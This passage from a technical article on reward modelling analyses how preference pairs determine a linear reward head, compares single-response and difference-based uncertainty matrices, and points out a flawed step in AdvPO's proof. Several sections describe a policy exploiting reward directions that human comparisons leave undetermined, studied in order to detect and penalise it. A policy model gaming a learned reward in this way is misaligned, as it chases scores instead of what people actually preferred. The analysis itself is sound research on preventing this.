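Only the first term reflects what people compared. The second is large along directions that encode the prompt's topic, language or length, and the third is large along whatever all embeddings have in common. The Mahalanobis distance that Miao and colleagues use subtracts an average embedding, which removes the third term but keeps the second.

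A related identity holds for every individual pair, however the responses were chosen. With $s = \phi(x,y^+) + \phi(x,y^-)$ for the sum of the two embeddings,

$$\phi(x,y^+)\phi(x,y^+)^\top + \phi(x,y^-)\phi(x,y^-)^\top = \tfrac{1}{2}\,dd^\top + \tfrac{1}{2}\,ss^\top.$$

The single-response matrix therefore gives the sum of the embeddings as much weight as their difference, although the Bradley-Terry likelihood depends only on the difference.

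Other ways of choosing responses change what the difference matrix covers. If the second response is an edited copy of the first, most of $e_1$ and $e_2$ cancels, so the pair covers only the edit. If one response always comes from a strong model and the other from a weak one, the means differ too. Every pair then adds the same difference in means, and the matrix covers that one direction very well. Asking a model for contrasting answers makes $e_1$ and $e_2$ negatively correlated along the directions of contrast, so each pair covers those directions better than two independent draws from the same spread of answers would.

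### Lopsided pairs

How much a pair contributes depends on both its difference vector $d$ and a weight of $p(1-p)$, where $p = \sigma(w^\top d)$. The difference matrix leaves out this weight, which comes from differentiating the loss $-\log\sigma(w^\top d)$ twice and also appears in the covariance formula that Zhu and colleagues derive for large samples. The table shows how many pairs it takes to contribute as much as one evenly matched pair with the same difference vector.

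| Reward gap | Chance that the better response wins | $p(1-p)$ | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 5.5 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 0.0099 | 25 |

Han and colleagues use the same weights in their formula for the variance of a fitted gap, giving each comparison a conductance of $p(1-p)$ instead of 1. If A, B and C are equally good, ten comparisons of A with B and ten of B with C leave the gap between A and C with a standard error of about 0.9. With a gap of 1, the better response wins 73% of the time.

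Sun and colleagues' error bound for reward gaps has $p(1-p)$ in the denominator, and they conclude that people should compare responses of similar quality. This is right for learning about directions that don't affect the predicted gap, but a pair with a gap of zero carries no information about the overall scale of the head. The squared gap times $p(1-p)$ measures how much a pair reveals about that scale. It is largest at a gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time, so a good dataset also needs some pairs in which one response is clearly better.

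The weight is also a local measure of how well a label distinguishes between heads that are already close to the truth. Before training, when the head is zero, every predicted chance is one half, and even a pair that people decide 99% to 1% helps a great deal by ruling out heads that rank it the wrong way round. The unweighted difference matrix is exactly four times the information at a head of zero, so it describes what an untrained model could learn from the pairs. The weighted version describes how precisely the pairs determine the head after training.

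### What fills the gaps

Training still produces some value along every undetermined direction. A gradient step on one pair changes the head by

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(1-p)\,d,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $p$ is the predicted chance of the observed choice. Each step adds a multiple of a difference vector, so after any number of steps the head is its starting value plus a weighted sum of difference vectors. Its component along an undetermined direction is exactly what it was before training. If the head starts from random numbers, the trained model's rewards still depend on those numbers wherever a response has a component along such a direction.

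Adam, a common optimizer for large networks, is a partial exception because it rescales each coordinate separately. If every difference vector is $(3,1)$, plain gradient descent moves the head only along $(3,1)$. Adam's first step moves both coordinates by the same amount, along $(1,1)$, so the head also moves along the undetermined direction $(1,-3)$. That movement depends on the choice of coordinates and reflects no label.

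*Weight decay*, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, pulls undetermined components towards zero. This can be very slow in fine-tuning. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.01, a common version multiplies the head by 0.9999999 at each step, so 10,000 steps shrink these components by about 0.1%.

When the heads of an ensemble share an embedding and start from different random values, plain gradient descent preserves their initial disagreement along directions that the preference pairs leave undetermined. The ensemble therefore correctly shows uncertainty there, but the amount depends only on the spread of the starting values. If all the heads start at zero, they agree perfectly along those directions, so the variance is zero where there is no evidence. The constant $\lambda$ plays the same role in the uncertainty width as the spread of starting values does in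 the ensemble.

The data can also determine the sign of a component without determining its size. For separate rewards, Han and colleagues cite Ford's 1957 result that a finite best fit exists only if a chain of wins leads from any response to any other. If A wins all its comparisons, raising A's reward always improves the fit. The same happens with embeddings when the difference vectors are linearly independent, which requires that there be no more pairs than embedding dimensions. Some head then ranks every pair correctly, and doubling its weights always lowers the loss, so the scale of the rewards depends on weight decay or on when training stops.

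### Reward functions that fit the same comparisons

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask what remains unknown about a reward function even with infinite data. They group together all reward functions that would produce the same data. If a group has more than one member, the reward is only *partially identifiable*. They study sequences of decisions in which each step earns some reward and the total reward determines how good a trajectory is.

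If people compare complete trajectories, and their errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, the data determine the total reward of every reachable trajectory up to one constant. All trajectories share this constant because the theorem allows comparisons between trajectories with different starting points. In RLHF, where the prompt is the starting point, each prompt has its own constant. The rewards of individual steps remain ambiguous even when the totals are known, because moving reward from one step to another can leave every total unchanged.

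If people always chose the better trajectory, even infinitely many comparisons would leave the scale of the reward unknown. Under the Bradley-Terry model, how often people mistakenly choose the worse trajectory shows how large the difference in reward is. Skalse and colleagues caution that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the errors. Measuring error rates directly also requires repeated comparisons of the same pairs, which preference datasets rarely contain, so a reward model has to infer them from similar pairs.

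In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) measure how much the remaining ambiguity matters for a given use. They call the set of rewards that fit the data the *feasible set*, and observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of it and treat it as the true reward. They propose choosing the answer whose worst-case error over the set is smallest, and reporting that error.

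Suppose infinite data have fixed the determined part of a linear head, which has length 3, and developers assume that the whole head has length at most 5. The undetermined part can then have any length up to $\sqrt{25-9} = 4$. If the difference between two responses has an undetermined component of length 0.5, the true gap can be up to 2 above or below the value that the determined part gives. That is enough to reverse a ranking that looked 88% certain. The uncertainty width covers both sampling error and undetermined directions in one formula, but only the sampling error shrinks with more data.

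Developers can also treat different gaps differently. In the robotics paper *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) first identify which features a person's demonstrations covered poorly. They then start preference learning with a flat prior on the weights of those features, equivalent to $\lambda = 0$ along them. They keep what the demonstrations showed about well-covered features and hold the weights of irrelevant ones near zero. The robot then chooses comparisons that vary the poorly covered features and asks the person to concentrate on those features. If the person does so, a pair with the same values for those features gives no information. In simulation, the prior beat standard active preference learning by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. The method relies on a short list of named features, which a language model's embedding doesn't provide.

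### What real difference vectors contain

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) computed difference vectors for 550,000 preference pairs and found their principal components. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the difference vectors vary along them, so they are essentially the directions that the difference matrix covers best. The researchers used each component as a reward head, with no training on the labels except to choose its sign.

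The first component did about as well as a trained head on RewardBench. With embeddings from a 2-billion-parameter reward model, it scored 73.5% and the trained head scored 73.3%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were 86.9% and 86.2%. Other components did better on particular qualities. With the smaller model, the tenth component picked the more humorous response 96% of the time, compared with 69% for the trained head. Most of the components that did well were among the first 40. When the researchers combined components to fit a new user's preferences, using more than 100 of the 2,048 brought no further gain.

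This suggests that preference pairs vary mainly along a small part of the embedding space, but the evidence is indirect. Luo and colleagues did not examine the last components, which the pairs would barely determine, and they leave open whether these contain noise or subtle distinctions. Both models had already been trained as reward models, which separates good from bad responses in the embedding, so it is less surprising that the directions of largest variation predict preferences. Combining random heads also gives part of the gain from combining components. With the smaller model and five examples of each new preference, a mixture of 100 principal components reached 90%, a mixture of 100 random heads reached 85%, and the trained head scored 71% without adaptation.

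Their theoretical argument that a trained head should line up with a principal component doesn't hold. It approximates $1-\sigma(t)$ by $\tfrac12 + ct$ and treats $c$ as an unspecified constant, but $c$ is $-\tfrac14$. With difference vectors centred at zero, as the argument assumes, the only solution is then a head of zero. Without the centring, and with $\alpha$ for the strength of weight decay, the same approximation gives

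$$w \approx \tfrac12\Big(\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}[dd^\top] + 2\alpha I\Big)^{-1}\mathbb{E}[d].$$

The head is the average difference between chosen and rejected responses, multiplied by the inverse of a matrix proportional to the difference matrix. The experimental results don't depend on the flawed argument.

Difference vectors also vary greatly in length. Xie and colleagues, who proposed rescaling the loss for pairs with similar embeddings, compared the four categories of RewardBench. Reasoning pairs had the most similar embeddings and received the weakest updates, while chat and safety pairs were much further apart. Even among pairs with nearly equal prediction error, updates grew steadily with the distance between embeddings. Distance affects coverage more strongly than it affects updates, because each pair adds $dd^\top$ to the difference matrix, and this term grows with the square of the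 distance. A reasoning pair whose embeddings are a fifth as far apart as a safety pair's adds only 4% as much. Counting the pairs in each category would therefore overstate how well the data cover reasoning.

Rescaling the loss improved accuracy on reasoning by more than 5%. Rescaling can't add information to the labels, and if the linear Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, the ordinary loss would already be the most efficient one in large samples. The improvement probably comes from the layers beneath the head learning to separate responses that they had encoded almost identically. If people nearly always prefer correct code to a copy with one fatal error, that preference is present in the data, but no head of moderate length can fit it when the two embeddings are almost the same.

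In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) try to describe in words what the pairs in seven datasets can and cannot measure, which neither of these earlier studies does. They call a feature a *measurable preference* if the two responses in a pair differ on it. If the responses in every pair are either both secular or both traditional, for example, the dataset can't measure which kind people prefer, so that direction is undetermined. An *expressed preference* is a measurable preference that also predicts which response people chose.

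To find measurable preferences, they embed the responses with a general-purpose text model, subtract one embedding from the other, and train a *sparse autoencoder* on the differences. This network learns a list of 32 features and approximately rebuilds each difference from about 4 of them. A language model then describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", based on pairs in which the feature is prominent. Finally, a logistic regression estimates each feature's effect on people's choices.

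The short lists achieved 84% of the full text embeddings' improvement over guessing, and 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's. In one dataset, annotators had explained their choices in writing, and 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the four features active for that pair, compared with 33% for four inactive features chosen at random.

Two of the datasets show that how responses are sampled determines what people's labels can measure. Annotators for both PRISM and Community Alignment were told to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses were sampled independently from 21 language models, and its pairs differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. Community Alignment's responses came from one model prompted to give four responses with diverse values, and its pairs differ in content, such as whether an answer stresses environmental issues or offers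 practical steps. A developer could find out how the pairs differ before paying for any labels, because only the sign of each difference vector depends on which response the annotator prefers.

A measurable feature can still be misleading in a new context. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. Most of the annotators identified as centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggest they disliked these responses because sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A coverage measure that ignored the prompt would treat the feature as well supported everywhere, including on questions about the environment. Preferences also differ between datasets. Annotators for Anthropic HH preferred responses that deflected unethical requests, while refusing was the strongest disadvantage in LMArena, the public contest formerly called Chatbot Arena.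 Pooling the two datasets reduces the width along the refusal direction, although a single head can't represent both preferences.

The features are directions in a general text embedding, so they are only an approximate guide to a reward model's own embedding. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, because text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. Their method therefore leaves out the reasoning pairs, for which Xie and colleagues found the least separation. Listing what varies in a dataset also doesn't automatically show what is missing from it.

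### Comparing answers to different prompts

Nothing in the Bradley-Terry model requires both responses to answer the same prompt. Zhu and colleagues note in passing that their results extend to pairs with different prompts, and Sun and colleagues argue that such pairs may be better. If both prompts and both responses are independent draws, the means no longer cancel, and the expected product of the difference vector with itself becomes

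$$2\,\Sigma_{\text{within}} + 2\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}.$$

The only difference from the single-response matrix is the term $2mm^\top$, which comes from the overall average embedding. Such data would largely justify AdvPO's choice of matrix. In the comparison graph, the new lines join responses to different prompts, so one constant for the whole dataset replaces the separate offsets.

Sun and colleagues argue that comparing responses to different prompts improves label quality, because these responses tend to differ more in reward and annotators should find it easier to pick the better one. They prove this for a broad class of reward distributions. In their Gaussian example, suppose that rewards within a prompt and average rewards across prompts both have a variance of 1. Annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model then choose the better response in 67.5% of pairs from the same prompt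 and 72.5% of pairs from different prompts.

More correct labels do not necessarily give more information about the gaps that a policy has to learn. Some of the extra accuracy comes from pairs in which one prompt attracts better answers, and larger gaps have smaller weights $p(1-p)$. Comparisons across prompts also require estimating the prompts' offsets. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts with two responses each, and each prompt's offset is unrestricted. Comparing within prompts gives 1,000 labels, each about a gap between two answers to the same question. If people instead compare across prompts, using each response once and linking all the prompts, the model has to fit 999 relative offsets to 1,000 labels, which leaves almost no information about the gaps within prompts. The loss is smaller if a few features of the prompt predict its offset.

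It is also unclear what people would be judging. If asked whether a good poem is better than a correct proof, they may instead judge which request was harder or more interesting. The labels would then determine a direction, but that direction might not measure response quality.

Skalse and colleagues' results suggest another way to fix the zero point. When people can compare any fragments of behavior, including an empty one with a reward of zero, the data completely determine the reward of every possible step. The equivalent for a language model would be to ask whether a response is better than giving no response. This would link every answer to a common reference point, provided that giving no response is equally good for every prompt. Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two kinds of data always reduces the ambiguity if each determines something the other leaves open. Ratings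 of single responses could complement comparisons in this way.

### When the encoder learns too

These calculations treat the embedding as fixed, but developers usually train the encoder on the same pairs. For each pair, the loss pushes the chosen response's embedding along $w$ and the rejected one's along $-w$, in proportion to the prediction error, which stretches the difference vectors along the current head. The encoder gets no signal along directions in which the head has no weight, so the head's starting value also influences which distinctions the encoder learns to make.

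If the encoder memorizes the training pairs and separates them more than it separates new ones, the widths for new pairs will be too small, because a new difference vector is short compared with those in the matrix. Stretching a direction equally for all responses would hardly change the widths, since the query vector would grow along with the matrix. Developers can check for this problem by building a second matrix from pairs that they kept out of training.

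Training the encoder also reintroduces the prompt offset, because a full network can represent nearly any function of the prompt, which a linear head on a fixed embedding usually can't.

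## How far the single-response and difference measures can disagree

For the same pairs and query vector, the single-response width is at most about 1.4 times the difference width, but it can be hundreds of times smaller. A large single-response width is therefore good evidence that the comparisons cover a query poorly, while a small one is much weaker evidence that they cover it well.

### A bound in one direction only

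Let $A_{\text{single}}$ be the single-response matrix and $A_{\text{diff}}$ the difference matrix, built from the same $n$ pairs with the same $\lambda$. For any vector $u$ and any pair,

$$(u^\top d)^2 = (u^\top\phi^+ - u^\top\phi^-)^2 \le 2(u^\top\phi^+)^2 + 2(u^\top\phi^-)^2,$$

because the squared difference of two numbers is never more than twice the sum of their squares. Adding this up over all pairs and including the $\lambda$ terms gives

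$$u^\top A_{\text{diff}}\,u \;\le\; 2\,u^\top A_{\text{single}}\,u.$$

The widths use the inverse matrices, which reverses the inequality. The width of $q$ under a matrix $A$ is the largest value of $w^\top q$ among all vectors $w$ with $w^\top A w \le 1$. Any $w$ that meets this condition for $A_{\text{single}}$ has $w^\top A_{\text{diff}}\,w \le 2$, so $w/\sqrt2$ meets it for $A_{\text{diff}}$. Therefore

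$$\sqrt{q^\top A_{\text{single}}^{-1}\,q} \;\le\; \sqrt2\,\sqrt{q^\top A_{\text{diff}}^{-1}\,q}.$$

The factor of $\sqrt2$ can be understood as the effect of subtracting two separate ratings. The single-response matrix would be the right one if people had rated each response separately on a numerical scale, with a standard error of 1 per rating. The gap between two ratings would then combine two errors, making it $\sqrt2$ times as uncertain as a gap measured directly with the same error. Including the weights $p(1-p)$ in the difference matrix removes this factor because the weights are at most one quarter, and the single-response width is then never larger than the difference width.

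No fixed number bounds the ratio in the other direction. If no embedding is longer than $L$, the difference width can be up to

$$\sqrt{1 + 2nL^2/\lambda}$$

times the single-response width. The earlier example of an option that always duels itself reaches this limit. With 170,000 duels, $\lambda = 1$ and an embedding of length 1, the ratio is 583.

### One pair compared 10,000 times

A less extreme case uses the two-response example from Zhu and colleagues, in which the embeddings $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$ differ only in the second coordinate. Suppose people compare these two responses 10,000 times, and take $\lambda = 1$ with no $p(1-p)$ weights. The matrices are

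$$A_{\text{single}} = \begin{pmatrix} 20001 & 10000\\ 10000 & 10001\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_{\text{diff}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 10001\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top left entries of the two matrices are very different. All 20,000 embeddings have a first coordinate of 1, but all 10,000 difference vectors have a first coordinate of 0, so only $\lambda$ contributes to that entry of the difference matrix.

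Suppose the policy writes a new response with embedding $(3,0)$, and the reference response is $(1,0)$. The table gives the widths for the new response and for the response $(1,1)$ from the data, under each choice of matrix and query vector.

| Matrix | Query vector | New response (3, 0) | Compared response (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-response | Embedding | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Single-response | Difference from reference | 0.02 | 0.014 |
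| Difference | Embedding | 3 | 1 |
| Difference | Difference from reference | 2 | 0.01 |

The gap between the new response and the reference is twice the first weight of the reward head, and no comparison carries any information about that weight. The width of 2 in the last row is therefore right: it is exactly what it would be with no data at all. The gap between $(1,1)$ and the reference is the second weight, which people measured 10,000 times, so a width of 0.01 is also right. (With the $p(1-p)$ weights and two equally good responses, it would be 0.02.)

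The single-response matrix gives the new response a width of 0.02 or 0.03, which is far too small, because the first coordinate is common in the data but never varies within a pair. Subtracting the reference makes the width slightly smaller still. More data also makes the error worse. After a million comparisons of the same two responses, these widths fall to 0.002 and 0.003, while the difference matrix still gives 2 and 3.

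For the compared response, the single-response widths are about right as measures of the gap. The 0.014 is larger than the correct 0.01 by almost exactly the $\sqrt2$ in the inequality, so the bound can't be tightened. The 0.01 for the embedding alone is right only by coincidence. It is meant to measure the uncertainty of the response's absolute reward. That reward depends on the unmeasured first weight, so its uncertainty is far larger than 0.01.

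The difference matrix with the embedding as its query gives this absolute reward a width of 1, which is correct but not useful for choosing between responses. Using that width as a penalty would penalize a response that people had compared 10,000 times. The same combination can also give too little uncertainty. It gives a response with embedding $(0,0)$ a width of 0, although the response's gap from the reference depends on the unmeasured first weight and has a width of 1. Using the embedding alone is the same as choosing the origin as the reference, wherever it happens to be. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing the most common embedding in the data instead, so that the comparisons cover more of the resulting differences.

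### Consequences for the policy

AdvPO uses the combination in the second row, a single-response matrix with a difference as the query. Suppose the fitted first weight is 0.5, left over from a random starting value, and the policy could switch to always writing $(3,0)$. The fitted reward puts this response 1 above the reference. Even at $b^2 = 15$, the largest value Zhang and colleagues tried, AdvPO's worst-case head lowers this advantage only to 0.92, so the policy still gains by switching. With the difference matrix, $b^2 = 1$ would turn the advantage into a loss of 1.

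Under the single-response matrix, raising the multiplier $b$ enough to rule out the new response would also heavily penalize the compared one, because the new response's gap is only 1.4 times as uncertain as the gap that people measured 10,000 times. Under the difference matrix, the new response's gap is 200 times as uncertain as the other, so a wide range of multipliers would affect only the new response.

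The inequality compares the two matrices for the same query. In practice, methods often use different queries too, and then either measure can be much larger than the other. Suppose an unusual prompt adds a third coordinate of 5 to the embedding of every response, and no training prompt has this coordinate. The response $(1,1,5)$ has a width of about 5 under the single-response matrix when its embedding is the query. Its difference from the reference $(1,0,5)$ is still $(0,1,0)$, which has a width of 0.01 under the difference matrix. If the reward is linear in the embedding, the large width is a false alarm, because the unusual coordinate changes both rewards equally.

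### Moving the origin

The single-response widths in the table also depend on the choice of origin for the embeddings, which has no effect on the data or on any prediction. Subtracting $(1,0)$ from every embedding changes every reward by the same constant, so all the gaps and the training loss stay the same. The compared responses become $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$, the new response becomes $(2,0)$, and the reference becomes $(0,0)$.

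Both matrices are now the same:

$$A_{\text{single}} = A_{\text{diff}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 10001\end{pmatrix}.$$

All four combinations give the new response a width of 2 and the compared response a width of 0.01. The shift has raised the new response's single-response width from 0.03 to 2 without any new evidence. It leaves only the last row of the original table unchanged, because subtracting one embedding from another removes any constant that both contain.

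When a dataset has many prompts, shifting all the embeddings by the same amount isn't enough to repair single-response methods, because each prompt can add its own shared component. Subtracting each pair's average removes that component and leaves $d/2$ and $-d/2$. Together they contribute $\tfrac12 dd^\top$, so the repaired single-response matrix is the difference matrix with half as much weight on the data.

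### The missing step in AdvPO's proof

AdvPO's Theorem 3.1 would rule out the failure in the example if its $b$ stayed moderate as the data grew. It bounds the error of a single reward by $b$ times the single-response width, plus a constant. The proof appears in the appendix of the preprint; the paper's title at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 was *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. Its Step 1 asserts that, with high probability,

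$$(\hat w - w^*)^\top A_{\text{single}}\,(\hat w - w^*) \le b^2,$$

where $\hat w$ is the fitted head and $w^*$ is the true one. Step 2 then derives the bound on rewards. The mistake is in Step 1.

For that step, Zhang and colleagues borrow an argument from *Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (Li, Lu and Zhou, 2017), which studies problems such as choosing which news article to show a visitor. The learner shows one article and sees whether the visitor clicks. The chance of a click is $\mu(x^\top w^*)$, where $x$ is the article's feature vector and $\mu$ is an increasing function such as the logistic function. Each observation therefore depends on a single inner product.

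Their argument uses the function

$$G(w) = \sum_i \big[\mu(x_i^\top w) - \mu(x_i^\top w^*)\big]\,x_i,$$

which is zero at the true head. As $w$ moves, $G$ changes at the rate $\sum_i \mu'(x_i^\top w)\,x_i x_i^\top$. If the slope $\mu'$ is always at least some $\kappa > 0$, this matrix is at least $\kappa\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, so a head far from the true one must give a large $G$. At the fitted head, $G$ equals the sum of the feature vectors weighted by the random noise in the clicks, which is unlikely to be very large. The fitted head must therefore be close to the true one, as measured by $\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$.

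AdvPO's proof writes down a similar $G$ with two terms for each preference pair. Each term contains one response's embedding and the predicted chance that this response wins. But the two chances add up to 1, so an error in one is the opposite of the error in the other. The two terms combine into

$$G(w) = \sum_i \big[\sigma(w^\top d_i) - \sigma(w^{*\top}d_i)\big]\,d_i,$$

and the rate of change is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^\top$, with $p_i$ the predicted chance at $w$. This is the same curvature that Zhu and colleagues calculate directly from the loss, and it involves only difference vectors.

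Expanding one of the products shows what the borrowed argument leaves out:

$$dd^\top = \phi^+\phi^{+\top} + \phi^-\phi^{-\top} - \phi^+\phi^{-\top} - \phi^-\phi^{+\top}.$$

The first two terms are the pair's contribution to the single-response matrix. The other two arise because each predicted chance depends on both responses. In an undetermined direction, the last two terms cancel the first two exactly, so the curvature is zero even though the single-response matrix may be very large. Therefore, no positive multiple of that matrix can be a lower bound on the curvature.

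AdvPO's proof has a related error in its assumptions. It requires only $\kappa \ge 0$ but then divides by $\kappa^2$, whereas Li and colleagues require $\kappa > 0$. Correcting this would not fix the argument, because the logistic function's slope, though always positive, guarantees curvature only along the difference vectors.

The two-response example shows how badly Step 1 can fail. Suppose the true first weight is 1, the fitted one is 0, and the second weight is exactly right. The left side of the inequality in Step 1 is 20,001, so $b$ must be at least 141. With a million comparisons instead of 10,000, $b$ must be at least 1,414. The formula for $b$ in Li and colleagues' Lemma 3 grows only with the square root of a logarithm, so at a 5% chance of error it rises by about 17% between 10,000 and a million comparisons, while the required value rises tenfold.

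Since the theorem lets $b$ depend on the dataset, choosing $b = 141$ would keep it true. But the bound would be useless, because the margin of error for the gap between $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$ would be 2 after 10,000 direct comparisons. More comparisons would never shrink that margin, since $b$ would have to grow as fast as the width fell.

Lemma 3 also requires the smallest eigenvalue of $\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ to be at least 1, which means the data must cover every direction to some minimum extent. Checking this condition with difference vectors, which are the correct inputs, would have revealed the problem, because the smallest eigenvalue in the example is then 0. With single embeddings as the $x_i$, it is about 3,820, so the data seem to meet the condition easily.

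The theorem's assumption that the neural tangent kernel is positive definite doesn't fix this either. It means that the training responses' gradients are linearly independent, so some small change to the network's weights raises the reward of every training response by the same amount, to a first approximation. That change doesn't affect comparisons between those responses, so the assumption guarantees that the comparisons leave a direction in gradient space undetermined.

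### What a valid bound looks like

Li and colleagues' argument works for preference data if each pair is one observation and its difference vector is the input. Liu and colleagues describe this as the key idea behind confidence intervals for "reward contrasts", or differences between rewards. The sharpest version of the result bounds the error separately in each direction, but it requires a minimum number of comparisons. With an embedding of 4,096 numbers and the constants Li and colleagues give for logistic models, that minimum is over 300 trillion. Zhu and colleagues' Lemma 3.1 avoids such a condition by adding a multiple of the identity to the matrix and limiting the length of the head.

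Their lemma can also be converted into a valid bound for the single-response matrix. Let $\rho$ be the smallest value of

$$\frac{u^\top A_{\text{diff}}\,u}{u^\top A_{\text{single}}\,u}$$

over all directions $u$. Dividing the radius of the difference-based ellipsoid by $\sqrt\rho$ gives an ellipsoid for the single-response matrix that still contains the true head. In the example, $1/\sqrt\rho$ is about 141, the same factor as before. Developers can calculate $\rho$ for a real reward model from the two matrices alone, without any new labels. A value near 1 would largely justify AdvPO's theorem for that dataset, apart from its assumptions about the network.

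*Neural Dueling Bandits* avoids this mistake when it adapts the theory of wide networks to comparisons. Its proof bounds the error in the difference between two rewards, $f(x) - f(x')$, but not the error in $f(x)$ alone.

### When single-response scores still rank responses correctly

The error in the proof removes AdvPO's theoretical guarantee, but the method may still work in practice, and the experiments in which its width rose with the reward model's error are still evidence for it. The best defense of single-response scores is that a policy needs a useful ranking of responses more than correct margins of error. These scores can provide a useful ranking if new responses differ from the reference only in ways that the compared responses differed from each other.

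In the two-response example, suppose every new response has an embedding of the form $(1,t)$, and the reference is the average of the compared responses, $(1, 0.5)$. Ignoring $\lambda$, the two squared widths are

$$\text{single-response: } \frac{1}{2n} + \frac{2(t-0.5)^2}{n}, \qquad \text{difference: } \frac{(t-0.5)^2}{n}.$$

The first is twice the second plus a constant, so both measures rank these responses in the same order. The table compares three such responses with $(3,0)$, again with 10,000 pairs.

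| Response | Single-response matrix, embedding as query | Difference matrix, difference from the average as query |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| (1, 3) | 0.036 | 0.025 |
| (1, 10) | 0.135 | 0.095 |
| (3, 0) | 0.030 | 2.0 |

The single-response score correctly rates $(1,10)$ as much less certain than $(1,1)$. But it wrongly rates $(3,0)$ as more certain than $(1,3)$, even though the comparisons provide good evidence about $(1,3)$ and none about the first weight.

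The agreement extends to many prompts if the two responses in each pair are independent draws from the same model and each prompt's average embedding is at right angles to the directions along which its responses vary. The two matrices then agree on average along those directions, by the within-prompt calculation. Each prompt adds the same amount to the squared single-response width of all its responses, so it doesn't change their order.

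Real embeddings probably meet the second condition only roughly. For example, length is likely to vary both between prompts and between responses to the same prompt. If its variance between prompts is nine times its variance within them, the single-response width along the length direction is about a third of what it should be. The ranking still holds if this ratio is similar in every direction, but not if the embeddings vary along some directions almost entirely between prompts.

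Single-response scores also catch many of the worst responses. Zhu and colleagues motivate pessimism by suggesting that the embeddings of meaningful text usually lie on a low-dimensional surface and that a method should penalize rare responses whose embeddings leave it. If a response has a new third coordinate, as in $(1,0,1)$, both matrices give it a width of at least 1. The single-response matrix misses only directions that are common among the responses but rarely vary within a pair.

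How much this omission matters depends on how the developers use the reward. If they sample several answers from the model that wrote the compared responses and keep the highest-scoring one, the candidates should differ in much the same ways as the training pairs. Reinforcement learning is riskier because it pushes the policy in whatever direction raises the reward head's score. If the head has a leftover weight of 0.5 on the first coordinate, the policy can gain reward by increasing that coordinate, and the single-response width will barely change.

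Developers can watch for this during training by calculating both widths for the difference between the policy's average embedding and the reference, which takes one extra matrix-vector product per check. If the difference width rises much faster than the single-response width, the policy is moving in a direction that is common in the training responses but that people's comparisons don't cover.

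## Whether policy training needs absolute rewards

Comparisons leave each prompt's offset undetermined, but this matters only if the offset affects how developers use the reward. Training a policy on single prompts requires only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Developers need absolute rewards when they rank responses to different prompts, apply a fixed cutoff, or measure how much several reward models disagree about one response.

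### Training and selection within a prompt

With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, the optimal policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

Adding an offset $c(x)$ to every reward multiplies both the numerator and $Z(x)$ by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, so the policy stays the same. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the starting model writes two responses equally often. The optimal policy writes the higher-scoring one 88% of the time whether the reward model scores them 5 and 3 or −95 and −97.

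Solving the formula for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_0) + \beta\log Z(x)$, the relation that DPO uses to train a policy without a separate reward model. The first term is the policy's *implicit reward*. It equals the reward minus $\beta\log Z(x)$, an average of the rewards of the starting model's responses, weighted toward high rewards. The implicit reward is therefore already a difference from a reference, and both sets of scores above give the same values, 0.57 and −1.43. One method in *RewardUQ* estimates uncertainty by switching off random parts of a DPO-trained network and measuring how much the implicit reward varies. The free offset doesn't affect that estimate, as long as the calculation leaves out $\beta\log Z(x)$.

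In practice, training works by sampling responses and changing the probability of each in proportion to its *advantage*, which is its reward minus a baseline. The table shows how four methods compared in *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculate the advantage. It omits the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

| Method | Advantage of a response |
|---|---|
| ReMax | Its reward minus the reward of the policy's greedy response to the same prompt |
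| RLOO | Its reward minus the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt |
| GRPO | Its reward minus its group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation |
| REINFORCE++, one response per prompt | Its reward minus the average over the whole batch of prompts, divided by the batch's standard deviation |

A *greedy* response consists of the most probable token at every step. The offset cancels exactly in the first three methods, so Xu and colleagues could train with RLOO on reward gaps alone. The offset also doesn't affect best-of-$n$ selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ responses to a prompt.

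In the fourth method, the offset stays in each advantage but does not change the expected update. Its contribution to that update is $c(x)\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$, which equals $c(x)$ times the gradient of the sum of all the response probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero.

The offset does add noise to the updates. Suppose a policy with one adjustable number writes two responses equally often, and training uses no baseline. With rewards of 1 and 0, the update from one sample has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Adding 100 to both rewards leaves the mean at 0.25 but raises the standard deviation to about 50, so an equally precise update takes about 40,000 times as many samples.

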